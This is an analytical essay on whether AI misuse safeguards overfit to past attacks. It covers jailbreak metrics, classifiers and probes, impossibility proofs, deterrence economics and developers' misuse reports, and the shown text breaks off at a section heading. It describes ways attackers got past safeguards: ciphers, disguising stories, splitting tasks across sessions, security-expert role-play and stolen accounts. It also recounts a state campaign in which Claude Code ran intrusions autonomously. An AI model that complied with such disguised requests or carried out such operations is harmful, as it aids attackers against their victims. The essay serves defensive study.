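# Overfitting AI misuse safeguards to the attacks already observed

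## How misuse safeguards learn from past attacks, and what overfitting means here

Misuse safeguards are the measures companies take to try to stop people from using large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, for serious harm, such as writing malware or working towards a chemical weapon. Developers train the model to refuse, run separate programs that check conversations, and suspend accounts that break the rules. They build much of this from experience, by studying the abuse they have caught, the tricks people have published and the findings of red-teamers (testers with permission to break in), and then changing the safeguards so that the same methods stop working.

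In statistics, a model overfits when it matches the data used to build it so closely that it does badly on other data. A safeguard could likewise stop almost all of last year's attacks but few of next year's. How serious this problem is depends on how developers build and update safeguards, and on how much new attacks differ from old ones.

### The layers of a safeguard

The innermost layer is refusal training. Developers reward the model during training for declining harmful requests, which deals with people who simply ask. It does much less against people who try to get round it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, replayed a sample of the prompts that red-teamers had written against Claude, the model of the AI company Anthropic. A version without refusal training gave substantial harmful detail in response to about 16% of them, and refusal training only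 brought this down to about 14%. (Both figures are low, probably because the red-teamers had often reworded their questions so heavily that the meaning changed.)

The big drop came from classifiers, separate models that label a text as harmful or harmless. An input classifier, which checks the user's prompt, cut the figure to 2%, and adding an output classifier cut it to 0.5%. The output classifier scores the answer as the model produces each token (a word or piece of a word), and the system stops the answer once the score passes a threshold. Each classifier can catch attacks that the other misses. For example, a user might set up a private code so that the answer looks meaningless on its own, so Sharma and colleagues trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up such codes.

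Running a second language model over every conversation takes a lot of compute. An activation probe is a classifier that needs almost no extra compute, because it works on the guarded model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model already computes for each token. In its simplest form, the probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and averages over all the tokens in the prompt. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In the best arrangement, the probe classifies the clear cases and a language model handles the doubtful ones, which make up fewer than 10% of prompts. This combination missed fewer attacks than the language model alone. Anthropic's researchers report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that probes also seem to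 pick up signals that text classifiers miss. OpenAI is developing something similar, according to Kumari in *Explained*, a newspaper guide to jailbreaks from November 2026.

Account monitoring covers more than a single conversation because a user can split a harmful project into many harmless-looking requests that will each pass when checked individually. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a system that summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together to find accounts whose activity looks harmful only in aggregate. Staff can then warn the user or close the account. An older Anthropic statement, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, adds that rules and thresholds trigger automatic actions and that people review edge cases.

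All of these safeguards depend on the usage policy, the written rules that define what counts as misuse, because it supplies their labels. In July 2026 Anthropic published the scheme for the cybersecurity classifiers on its model Claude Fable 5, which has four categories: prohibited (such as ransomware), high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use, and benign (such as debugging and patching). Someone has to decide which category a request belongs to before anyone can train a classifier on it.

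### The update cycle

Each layer changes in roughly the same way. Somebody notices an attack, somebody labels it, the developer turns it into training data or a rule, and the new version goes live.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers its protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, gives the most detail. To notice attacks, the company pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting the most dangerous kind of jailbreak, hires firms to watch forums and black markets, and runs slower, stronger classifiers over conversations after the fact. A single reported attack is too little data to train on well, so the next step is to generate more like it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, had a language model summarise the strategy behind an observed attack and then write similar attacks on other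 harmful topics, 1,000 for each strategy. They retrained an input classifier on these attacks and harmless queries. They also tried a cruder method, which blocks any prompt that matches a text pattern.

Anthropic estimates that building a new classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it takes one or two hours, though putting it into production can take days. Overall, it allows one to ten days for such adjustments, and weeks or months for attacks that expose a fundamental weakness.

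Changing a policy used to require collecting new examples of violations and retraining the classifier (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's newer classifiers instead take a written policy as input, so staff can edit the text without retraining. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* reports that OpenAI uses an internal tool of this type to change safety policies in production faster than retraining would allow. This helps when the definition of harm changes, but it is less clear that it helps with disguised requests, because the classifier still has to recognise them as something the policy forbids.

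Developers can partly address overfitting by repairing safeguards quickly, because no single repair then has to cover many attacks. In May 2025, Anthropic forecast that highly effective, publicly known jailbreaks covering a whole domain would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. That forecast depends entirely on detection, the first step of the cycle, because an attack that nobody reports and no monitor flags never becomes training data.

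### Jailbreaks and how researchers count them

A jailbreak is a way for a user to phrase a request so that a model gives help its safeguards are meant to block. Prompt injection is a separate problem, in which instructions hidden in a web page or file make the model act against its user's intent. Researchers often test defences against both.

A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, so someone who has it can keep asking questions for weeks. Researchers use different thresholds. In Anthropic's test, Sharma and colleagues gave red-teamers ten questions and required answers to all ten, each with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. The research nonprofit FAR.AI, in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), counts any attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. A technique that works on eight questions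 in ten is therefore universal by FAR.AI's definition but not by Anthropic's. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, grades scope on a scale, described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The scale runs from zero, for a jailbreak that works on one fixed action or target, to three, for one that works across unrelated categories of cyberattack.

Three measures recur in the research.

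- Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful help. If 440 of 10,000 jailbreak prompts get through, the rate is 4.4%, which is the figure Kumari gives for Anthropic's classifiers in one test, down from 86% without them.
- False positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the safeguard wrongly blocks or flags. If it blocks 19 of 5,000 harmless conversations, the rate is 0.38%.
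- AUC, short for area under the curve and also written AUROC, is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Suppose three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5.

An attack success rate depends on both the model and the list of attacks. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had only refusal training to protect it, 14% of the red-teamers' prompts succeeded. Against a newer version of the same model, also protected only by refusal training, 86% of the prompts on the list behind Kumari's figure succeeded, but Sharma and colleagues had removed prompts from that list that failed even on an unrestricted model. Success rates also mean little without the false positive rate. The prototype that withstood thousands of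 hours of red-teaming refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for a product anyone could sell. A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. Developers adjust the trade-off between successful attacks and false positives by moving the threshold for blocking. To be safe, Anthropic blocks a band of requests that are probably harmless. It calls this band a "safety margin" and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

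AUC does not depend on a choice of threshold, so it is useful for comparing detectors. For the same reason, it does not show how many attacks will get through at the threshold a developer uses. Studies such as *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) therefore report it alongside true and false positive rates.

### Three failures that share a name

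People use "overfitting" for at least three failures, and a safeguard can have one without the others. Here, *m(f, D)* is the share of harmful prompts from a source *D* that a detector *f* misses.

- Memorising: the detector misses few prompts in its training set and many fresh prompts from the same source *D*. Developers can catch this by setting aside a random part of *D* and testing on it.
- Failing on data from another source: *m(f, D)* is low even on fresh prompts, but *m(f, D′)* is high when the prompts come from a different collection *D′*, perhaps longer or in another style. Setting aside part of *D* cannot reveal this.
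- Failing against an opponent who reacts: the attacker tries prompts, sees what gets through and does more of that. There is no fixed source to test on. What matters is the largest *m(f, D′)* over every *D′* that the attacker has the skill and money to produce.

The Gemini probes show the difference between memorising training data and failing on new kinds of input. Kramár and colleagues passed over their training data 1,000 times, which makes memorising more likely, and saw little or none of it on their validation sets. But probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. This is partly because a probe that averages over tokens dilutes a harmful passage in a long prompt. A 50-token passage makes up 50% of the average in a 100-token prompt but 0.5% in a 10,000-token prompt. The researchers recovered much of the lost accuracy without training on long prompts, by redesigning the probe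 to use the highest-scoring tokens or stretches of text. However, they say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adapt.

A good result on held-out data from the same source is weak evidence that a safeguard will work in use. It rules out memorisation, which was hardly a problem in this case.

### Degrees of novelty

"New attack" is just as loose a phrase. It helps to have a scale.

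A repeat uses the same technique as an earlier attack, perhaps with a different harmful topic. Very rigid safeguards can stop repeats. For instance, Anthropic finds child sexual abuse images by comparing digital fingerprints of uploaded pictures with databases of known material, which works only if someone has already catalogued the picture.

A variant is a modified form of a known technique. In one test, Peng and colleagues showed the defence harmful requests written in certain codes, then attacked it with a different code. A new family is a kind of technique not seen before, so the defender has no earlier example to modify.

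An adaptive attack is one the attacker changes in response to the particular defence. It doesn't fit well at the end of the scale, because the term describes how the attacker works more than how strange the result looks. If a small variant is enough to get through, an adaptive attacker will stop there.

Papers do not use these words consistently. Peng and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" for a set of variants. The 5,681 held-out attempts of Sharma and colleagues combine text changes missing from the training data, some entirely novel jailbreaks and some attempts aimed specifically at classifier-guarded systems. Good scores on these two tests are evidence of different things.

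### The claim and its rival

The claim has two parts. The first, about techniques, is that safeguards built from observed attacks stop repeats and many variants of those attacks, but may fail against new families of attacks and adaptive attacks. The reasoning is that observed attacks cover only some of the possible techniques. *DoubtProbe* (2026), a paper on jailbreak defence, describes the space of jailbreaks as open-ended, fast-changing and hard to list in advance. Similarly, FAR.AI says in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that text filters are useful against known attack patterns, but that obfuscation or indirect phrasing can often get past them, so developers should not rely on them alone.

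The other part concerns skilled attackers, who may send requests that look nothing like common abuse and may need no jailbreak at all. In its July 2026 framework, Anthropic scores skill at jailbreaking separately from skill in the harmful field. It also concedes that in high-risk security work, a legitimate request and a harmful one can differ only in who is asking and under what authority, which the text of a prompt may not show. Anthropic's earlier safeguards report focuses on people with basic scientific training who need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and Anthropic admits that protection is lower where a small amount of guidance is enough. A small amount might be enough for an expert.

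The opposing claim is that attacks have enough in common for defences to carry over to new ones. However a request is disguised, the attacker wants the same harmful information, and an output classifier can look for that. Successful attacks may also have something in common inside the model. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) studies LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model that takes images and text, and identifies a direction in its activations that separates successful jailbreaks from refusals. Pushing the activations along that direction made the model comply with 68% to 80% of requests it had refused, compared with under 2% for a random direction. A defence using a direction estimated from one dataset also worked on others, and a direction estimated from 50 jailbreaks and 50 refusals in a single category of harm protected against the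 other four categories tested. The tests used fixed collections of attacks on one small model, so they are better evidence that the defence carries over to other datasets than that it would hold against attackers who adapt to it.

*Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) also finds that defences can carry over between techniques. Its defence, trained on the building blocks of two or three published attack methods, also worked on attacks built from different blocks. It did especially well when the unseen attack was structured like the training methods, which is encouraging for variants but doesn't show how well it would handle attacks that are structured differently. Anthropic goes further and expects its system to grow more robust as repairs accumulate, because defences against one category of jailbreak can work against entirely novel ones. In the same report, Anthropic predicts that some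 attacks will get past these defences completely and will need a different kind of protection.

The two sides agree almost entirely about repeated attacks and mostly about variants. They disagree about how often a new family of attacks still has the features a detector already responds to, and whether an attacker trying to remove those features can do so easily. An expert who makes a plausible request is a harder case for the optimists, because the request involves no jailbreak, so the structure that jailbreaks share doesn't help detect it.

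## Why a high average detection rate can hide failure on rare attacks

Developers usually judge a detector by the share of attacks it catches across a whole collection. That share depends mostly on the most frequent attacks, and so does the detector's training. If the rare attacks are also the most dangerous, a detector with an excellent score can still be a poor safeguard.

### Two ways to add up the same errors

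Sort attacks into types, and let *pᵢ* be the share of attempts that belong to type *i* and *mᵢ* the share of those attempts that the detector misses. Leaving harmless requests aside, training pushes down the average error:

average error = Σ *pᵢ mᵢ*

Expected harm has one more factor, *hᵢ*, the harm done by a successful attempt of type *i*:

expected harm per attempt = Σ *pᵢ hᵢ mᵢ*

Suppose a developer faces 10,000 attempts, of which 9,990 are common and 10 come from experts. The detector catches 99% of the common ones and 20% of the expert ones. Suppose also that a successful expert attempt does 1,000 times as much harm as a common one. (All of these numbers are invented.)

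| | Attempts | Share caught | Missed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 9,990 | 99% | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Expert | 10 | 20% | 8 | 8,000 |
| All | 10,000 | 98.92% | 107.9 | 8,099.9 |

If every expert attempt got through, the overall rate would fall only to 98.90%. Chance alone moves results in a test this size by about 0.1 percentage points, so nobody would notice the drop. But experts already cause almost 99% of the harm, and they would cause more than half of it even if a successful expert attack were only 13 times as harmful as a successful common one.

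The average also gives developers the wrong incentive. Raising the catch rate on common attempts from 99% to 99.1% stops ten more attempts, while catching every expert attempt stops only eight more. A developer who looks only at the overall rate and has to choose between these improvements will choose the first. Testing on a smaller sample makes the problem worse, because a random 1,000 of these attempts would include one expert attempt on average, and none about 35% of the time.

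This arithmetic shows that the average would look much the same whether detectors did well or badly against experts. It doesn't show that real detectors do badly. If the same features reveal both common and rare attacks, training on the common kind will also help with the rare kind.

To avoid weighting attack types by how common they are, developers can report a separate catch rate for each type and give rare types more weight in training. Peng and colleagues' method roughly does the second, since it generates as many artificial examples for a strategy seen once as for one seen every day. I think this approach deals with much of the problem for rare attacks that somebody has noticed. It can't help with a type that has no examples.

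The calculations also assume a fixed mix of attacks, but attackers can switch to whatever works. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, give a lower bound on the expected loss in this case. If a fraction α of uses come from an adversary who obtains forbidden output with probability σ, and each success causes a loss of at least λ, the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ. If one use in a million is adversarial, the success rate is one half and each success causes a loss of at least $10 million, the expected loss is at least $5 per use. The formula doesn't include the average error on ordinary traffic, so reducing that error doesn't reduce this loss unless σ also falls.

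### Estimating the attacks missing from the log

The standard way to estimate the chance that the next attack will be of a type nobody has recorded is the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. It is the number of logged attacks whose type appears exactly once, divided by the total number of logged attacks. If 30 of 1,000 logged attacks are of types seen only once, the chance that the next attack is of an unseen type is about 3%.

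We can see why this works by removing each of the 1,000 attacks from the log in turn and checking whether its family still appears among the other 999. It does for 970 of them. The other 30 would have been new to someone who had seen only the rest. If the next attack is like one drawn at random from the same source, it should have about a 3% chance of being from a new family.

Even on these terms, the result is only partly reassuring, because a detector that caught every attack from a known family and none from an unseen family would still score about 97%. The estimate also doesn't measure how harmful the missed 3% would be.

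A bigger problem is that attackers don't choose techniques at random. Someone who finds that known techniques no longer work will look for one the developer hasn't dealt with, so the next serious attack may be new because the developer has already dealt with the recorded ones. A family of attacks that every monitor misses is also never counted, however often people use it, and such gaps are more likely when attackers keep a working jailbreak to themselves.

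Copying distorts the estimate in another way. Suppose someone publishes a jailbreak from a family already seen more than once, and 9,000 copies of it arrive. The log now holds 10,000 attacks but still has 30 families seen once, so the estimate drops from 3% to 0.3%. That may be a fair forecast for the next attempt, which will probably be another copy, but skilled attackers are still inventing new families as fast as before.

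So the estimate is useful for planning against the many people who reuse attacks they find online. For other attackers it is closer to a guess, and it also depends on how finely the analyst divides attacks into families.

### Why safety training covers less ground than the model

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why a model that refuses a plainly worded request would answer a disguised version of it. Researchers still use both explanations.

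Wei and colleagues called the first "competing objectives". Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. An attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would conflict with the other two aims. One type of attack included harmless-looking instructions about the form of the answer, which made a refusal unlikely. When Wei and colleagues reversed those instructions, the model stopped giving harmful answers.

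The second reason, "mismatched generalization", is closer to overfitting. A model learns from a huge range of text, including unusual encodings, rare languages and odd formats, but its safety training uses far less data. As a result, the model can interpret and act on some inputs that are unlike anything it was trained to refuse.

Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 with attacks built on these two ideas. They used 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming, which had informed the models' safety training, and a second set of 317 requests that they did not look at until they had finished collecting data. The attacks succeeded on over 96% of the requests, including all 32 from the red-teaming set. The result on the red-teaming set is the most relevant here because the developers had already dealt with those requests in their original wording. However,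 the researchers counted any on-topic answer as a success without checking its accuracy, and the models they tested were from early 2023.

Later work mostly supports the diagnosis. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* still sorts attacks into these two groups. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) applies the same groups to requests disguised as verse or stories, and concludes that both weaknesses probably operate together. Qwen3-max, one of the models tested, failed on 94% of 40 such stories. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) combined techniques that have little effect on their own and got harmful answers in five of seven harm categories, up from one. This is weak evidence, because they used only 70 prompts and a single small model.

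*Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) reports that many attacks of the mismatched kind got past refusal but produced poor answers, probably because models work less well in ciphers and in languages they have seen little of. This lowers the harm these attacks do, *hᵢ*, for now, but they may become more dangerous as models get better at ciphers and those languages.

Wei and colleagues doubted that larger models would fix either problem. Scale does not remove a conflict between objectives, and it may widen the gap between what a model understands and what its safety training covers. They argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning that a safeguard should be as sophisticated as the model it guards, since otherwise an attacker can exploit any of the model's abilities that the safeguard lacks. Activation probes partly achieve this, because if the guarded model has understood a disguised request, a probe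 may detect its meaning. However, the probe still has to learn from examples which activations indicate harm, so parity of understanding doesn't by itself eliminate overfitting.

### The proof that some prompt always gets through

Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the stronger claim that no fixed set of guardrails can ever be complete. Vassilev's article *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (*IEEE Security & Privacy*, 2026) bases this claim on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the result that no finite set of rules can prove every truth of mathematics.

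The preprint, Vassilev (2025), sets out the steps:

1. The set of forbidden prompts is infinite, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless text.
2. Pick a large number *n*, and consider the statement "every program that prints prompt *x* is longer than *n*". Only finitely many programs have length *n* or less, and each prints at most one prompt. So the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
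3. Suppose that a checker could verify the statement for some forbidden prompt. Then someone could write a program that tries every prompt and every proof until the checker accepts one, and prints the prompt in question.
4. That program is short. The only part of it that grows with *n* is the number *n* itself, which takes about log₂ *n* bits to write down. For large *n*, the program is therefore shorter than *n*, and it has printed a prompt that no program so short can print.

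This is a contradiction, so the checker cannot verify the statement for any forbidden prompt, even though it is true of infinitely many of them. Vassilev concludes that, for any policy, some adversarial prompts will evade it.

The steps don't establish that conclusion. The checker can't verify a fact about the length of the programs that print a prompt, but blocking the prompt doesn't require knowing that length. The search in the third step goes through the forbidden prompts in order of length, which requires a way to tell which prompts are forbidden, and anyone who had that would already have a perfect guardrail. Also, a guardrail that blocks everything is finite and impossible to evade, so any correct version of the claim has to require that harmless requests get through.

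Amer and colleagues give such a version for guards that check a model's output. If the model can produce any text, then a guard that blocks everything forbidden and passes everything permitted exists exactly when some algorithm can decide whether a given text breaks the policy. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases, but not for a rule against programs that would do something harmful when run, so every guard for that rule will misjudge infinitely many outputs.

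Real models stop at a maximum length, so the forbidden outputs form a finite list. A perfect guard therefore exists in principle, though nobody could write the list out. Vassilev extends his theorem to models with limited input and adds that there are not enough resources on Earth to test every prompt that would fit. That is surely right, but it is a practical limit rather than a proof that a perfect guard is impossible. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) reach a similar position for AI agents that write and run programs. With limits on memory and running time, predicting whether an agent will run a dangerous program becomes possible, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows a method for such problems that stays fast as they grow. They also show why blacklists of programs are weak, because adding steps that never run gives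 endless different programs that do the same thing.

None of these results shows how often a guardrail fails or how much effort an attacker needs. The first two could hold even for a guard that almost never makes a mistake on ordinary traffic. Vassilev notes that his proof does not show attackers how to construct an attack. No short program can print the prompts his proof concerns, and there is no reason to think a person would come up with them, or that a model would respond usefully if they did.

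The theorem also concerns a fixed set of guardrails, but developers update theirs. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) studies these updates. It assumes that each round of testing has at least some minimum chance of finding any given attack that still works, that repairs work, and that later updates don't undo them. Under these assumptions, developers eventually cover every attack in a finite collection. If the collection keeps growing, for example because models accept longer inputs, developers still eventually cover each particular attack, but there may always be others they haven't covered yet.

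In Majumdar and Chavan's model, rare attacks go unrepaired for longer. If one repair covers a whole family of attacks, and testing finds an open family with probability *η* per round, the expected time until repair is at most 1/*η* rounds. A family that turns up in half of rounds is repaired after about two rounds on average, while one that turns up in 1% may take 100. The model also assumes that updates never undo earlier repairs, which Majumdar and Chavan acknowledge is generous.

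### Making attacks too expensive

The best counterargument is that a safeguard doesn't have to stop every attack, as long as it makes a successful one cost more than it is worth. Vassilev takes this view, and NIST quotes him in a June 2026 announcement as saying that the aim is an economic equilibrium in which attackers can't afford to keep looking for new exploits. He recommends constant red-teaming, continuous updates, and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

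Majumdar and Chavan give a condition for when this works. In their model, the attacker and the defender race to find the same vulnerability, and the attacker profits from it until the defender repairs it. The attacker gives up if

discovery rate × repair rate ≥ (value to attacker × search productivity) ÷ cost of effort

In an example with invented numbers, a defender finds a given vulnerability in ten days on average (a rate of 0.1 per day) and takes five days to repair one that an attacker has exploited (0.2 per day), so the left side is 0.02. An attacker gains $1,000 for each day of access, and each unit of effort costs $1,000 and finds the vulnerability at a rate of 0.01 per day. The right side is 0.01, which is smaller than the left, so the attacker doesn't try.

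Suppose another attacker has the same skills and costs, but a day of access is worth $50,000 to them. The right side becomes 0.5. This attacker invests in 40 units of effort and, according to the model, wins the race 80% of the time. To deter them, the defender would have to make the product of the two rates 25 times larger.

I agree that blocking known jailbreaks helps against most attackers because it makes misuse harder. People who want to send spam or write crude malware have other options, and many will give up or go elsewhere if known jailbreaks stop working. A jailbreak can also make the model's answers worse. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that the loss tends to be greater on tasks that require more reasoning, which might include some of the most dangerous ones. But its main finding is that frontier models keep their capabilities when jailbroken,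 so developers shouldn't count on worse answers for much protection.

The reply is weakest for the ten experts in the first example. They are likely to search more productively, and some of them will value success very highly. Both raise the right side of the condition. The extra effort mostly deters people who would have done less harm, so a developer could greatly reduce the number of attacks without reducing expected harm by nearly as much.

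An attack also takes less effort once someone has found it. The model has one attacker searching for one vulnerability, but a jailbreak is text that its finder can easily share. Vassilev warns that after hackers find a weakness in one company's system, someone usually soon exploits it in other systems that share it. He also points out that new exploits for conventional software have often required the resources of a state, while language models take ordinary language as input, which offers far more ways to hide a harmful purpose.

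Developers can't easily tell whether they have made attacks expensive enough to deter attackers. Where FAR.AI's testers found no universal jailbreak, the *AI Security Leaderboard* gives only a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding one by random search, and a skilled attacker does not search at random. Even a developer who knew the cost might decide not to pay for full deterrence. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, the defender weighs spending against its own losses and often does best by accepting some successful attacks. If most of the harm from a successful attack falls on people outside the company, the company's best level of protection will be too low for everyone else.

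## What detected misuse looks like, and which attacks go unrecorded

The case against safeguards built from past attacks depends on the assumption that developers mostly record common attacks by people with little skill. The best public evidence on this is the reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish on misuse they have caught. These reports partly support the assumption, since the recorded ways of getting round safeguards are mostly simple, but some of the people using them are highly skilled.

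### What developers catch

Much detected misuse looks like office work. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers mainly use language models as everyone else does, for research and troubleshooting. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes two scam operations that very likely began in Cambodia. One ran a fake dating service, and the other posed as law firms that could recover money lost to earlier scams, using ChatGPT mostly for translation. Some scam workers hardly tried to hide, and gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware written by AI.

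The closest thing to a count of detected misuse is *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches what each account did to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. About 69% used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malware, and 65% used it to disguise files or code. Only 6.5% used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one compromised machine to others on the same network. Most of these people wanted help preparing an attack, and few had Claude working inside a victim's systems.

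Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on who the user was, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. They say better detection may explain part of the rise, but they also saw more people of low and moderate skill asking for help with live operations.

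A user's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of their score. If unskilled people with a capable model can do nearly as much damage as experts, rare expert attacks account for less of the total harm than in the invented example above, and safeguards trained on common misuse cover more of it. However, the correlation includes only people whom Anthropic caught, so it leaves out any skilled attackers who escaped notice, and they may be the most dangerous.

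### Skilled attackers and simple tricks

The main exception to the pattern of low-skill misuse is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and calls GTG-1002. Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude to try to get into the systems of about 30 companies and government agencies, according to *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Spokesman-Review. The hackers connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to ordinary open-source tools for security testing. Claude then ran large parts of the operation itself, including surveying networks, exploiting weaknesses, moving between machines and deciding which data to collect. Guru and colleagues report that the campaign compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, and gave it the maximum risk score of 100.

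The individual steps in the GTG-1002 campaign were unremarkable. It used 30 of the catalogued techniques, compared with a median of 16, but several accounts rated low-risk used more than 30. The campaign differed in that the hackers built software around the model to link the steps into one operation. A classifier that judges each request separately would have trouble telling these requests from common hacking or an authorised security test. Anthropic discovered the campaign by monitoring activity on its systems and is now developing ways to detect long chains of autonomous actions.

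Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026, GTG-1002's way of operating had spread to every class of attacker the company's team investigated. Anyone can now download free software that reproduces much of the set-up. A safeguard designed to catch GTG-1002 would therefore have had many later attacks to catch. This is a point in favour of learning from past attacks, since a rare attack that a developer notices early can be a good guide to the common attacks of the following year.

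The September 2026 cases include several more skilled groups. A Russian espionage group had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it. Engineers in Yemen used Claude Code in place of human programmers to write rocket guidance software, and test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. Virologists sought help with research on dangerous viruses.

Yet these people mostly used simple methods to get round safeguards. The engineers in Yemen hid the purpose of their software and split the work across sessions. Claude's safeguards blocked many of their requests, but these methods worked often enough to be useful. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw hackers linked to China use a technique it describes as simple, telling Gemini to act as a security expert. The group also wrote in May 2026 that attackers had not yet made a breakthrough in bypassing the core security of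 frontier models.

An attack can be new in what it does to the victim or in how it gets past the AI's safeguards. One Chinese-speaking group used Claude to find previously unknown flaws in a major security product, but searching software for flaws is familiar work. Anthropic says that none of the cyber operations it describes depended on an entirely novel technique. The reports show even less novelty in jailbreaks.

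This could mean that skilled attackers have no better methods, or that simple tricks worked well enough that nobody needed to reveal better ones. In the second case, the reports are poor evidence of how safeguards would perform once the simple tricks stop working.

### How attacks go missing

Developers learn from only some of the attacks that people can make. They log only the misuse they detect and review only part of what they log, and skilled attackers may hold back some of their attacks.

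Detecting misuse depends partly on luck. Anthropic finds it through detection tools, an enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources, according to the company's *Threat Intelligence*. A tip from outside investigators led it to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. In May 2026, one of its classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous. Anthropic then found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. The platform normally sent their requests through a service that does not retain conversations, so ordinary use would have left little for Anthropic to review.

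Attackers also hide among legitimate users. A French-speaking activist used only stolen access keys for a month, so the activity blended in with that of the keys' real owners. One account used for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Account monitoring works badly when several people share an account or one person uses several. The trade in stolen AI accounts is growing. Their average black-market price more than doubled in 2026, according to *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026).

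Other attacks reach the developer's systems only in part, or not at all. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that attackers increasingly appear to use several models for one purpose, so each developer sees only a fragment of the activity. In one case, ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The campaign appears to have gone ahead without ChatGPT, and OpenAI learned of this only because the same user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports.

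Google Threat Intelligence Group found criminals preparing to use an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a security flaw). It is highly confident that they developed the exploit with an AI model, but it does not believe the model was Gemini, so Google would not have found the attack in its Gemini logs.

Review removes more cases, because companies have to watch an enormous volume of activity and are wary of banning legitimate customers. Guru and colleagues could include only the banned accounts for which they had enough detail about what the user did. OpenAI disrupted and reported over 40 networks in the 20 months or so to October 2025, but actual misuse is probably far more widespread. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, makes that assumption.

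Companies' choice of which cases to publish also distorts what the public sees. Anthropic describes its September 2026 cases as the most notable and novel activity it has found, rather than typical misuse. Selecting such cases makes skilled attackers look more common than they are, while failing to detect skilled attackers has the opposite effect. Nobody outside the companies can tell which effect is larger, so the reports don't show the true share of expert attacks.

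The last filter is the attacker's decision whether to share a method. According to The Spokesman-Review, people share some jailbreaks widely but keep others secret so that companies cannot close the loophole first. Collections of jailbreaks gathered from public forums therefore contain only what people were willing to post. These public methods range from role-play to automated searches for text that overcomes a model's refusal. Logs of ordinary conversations can add attempts by people who never post their methods, but only if a company or its users agree to share the logs.

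These filters can multiply into a large distortion. Suppose people with common jailbreaks use 90% of them, monitors detect half of those attacks, and reviewers label 20% of the detected ones. The developer then learns from 9% of the common attacks it could have faced. Suppose experts use only 20% of what they have, monitors detect 5% of that, and reviewers label half of the detected attacks because they are interesting. The developer learns from 0.5% of the expert attacks. If 10 of the 10,000 attacks in its log came from experts, experts would account for about 1.8% of the attacks people could have made, which is 18 times their share of the log. (These numbers are invented, and the real ones are unknown.)

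A log ten times as long, collected the same way, would have the same bias, and so would the Good-Turing estimate computed from it.

### When it pays to save a jailbreak

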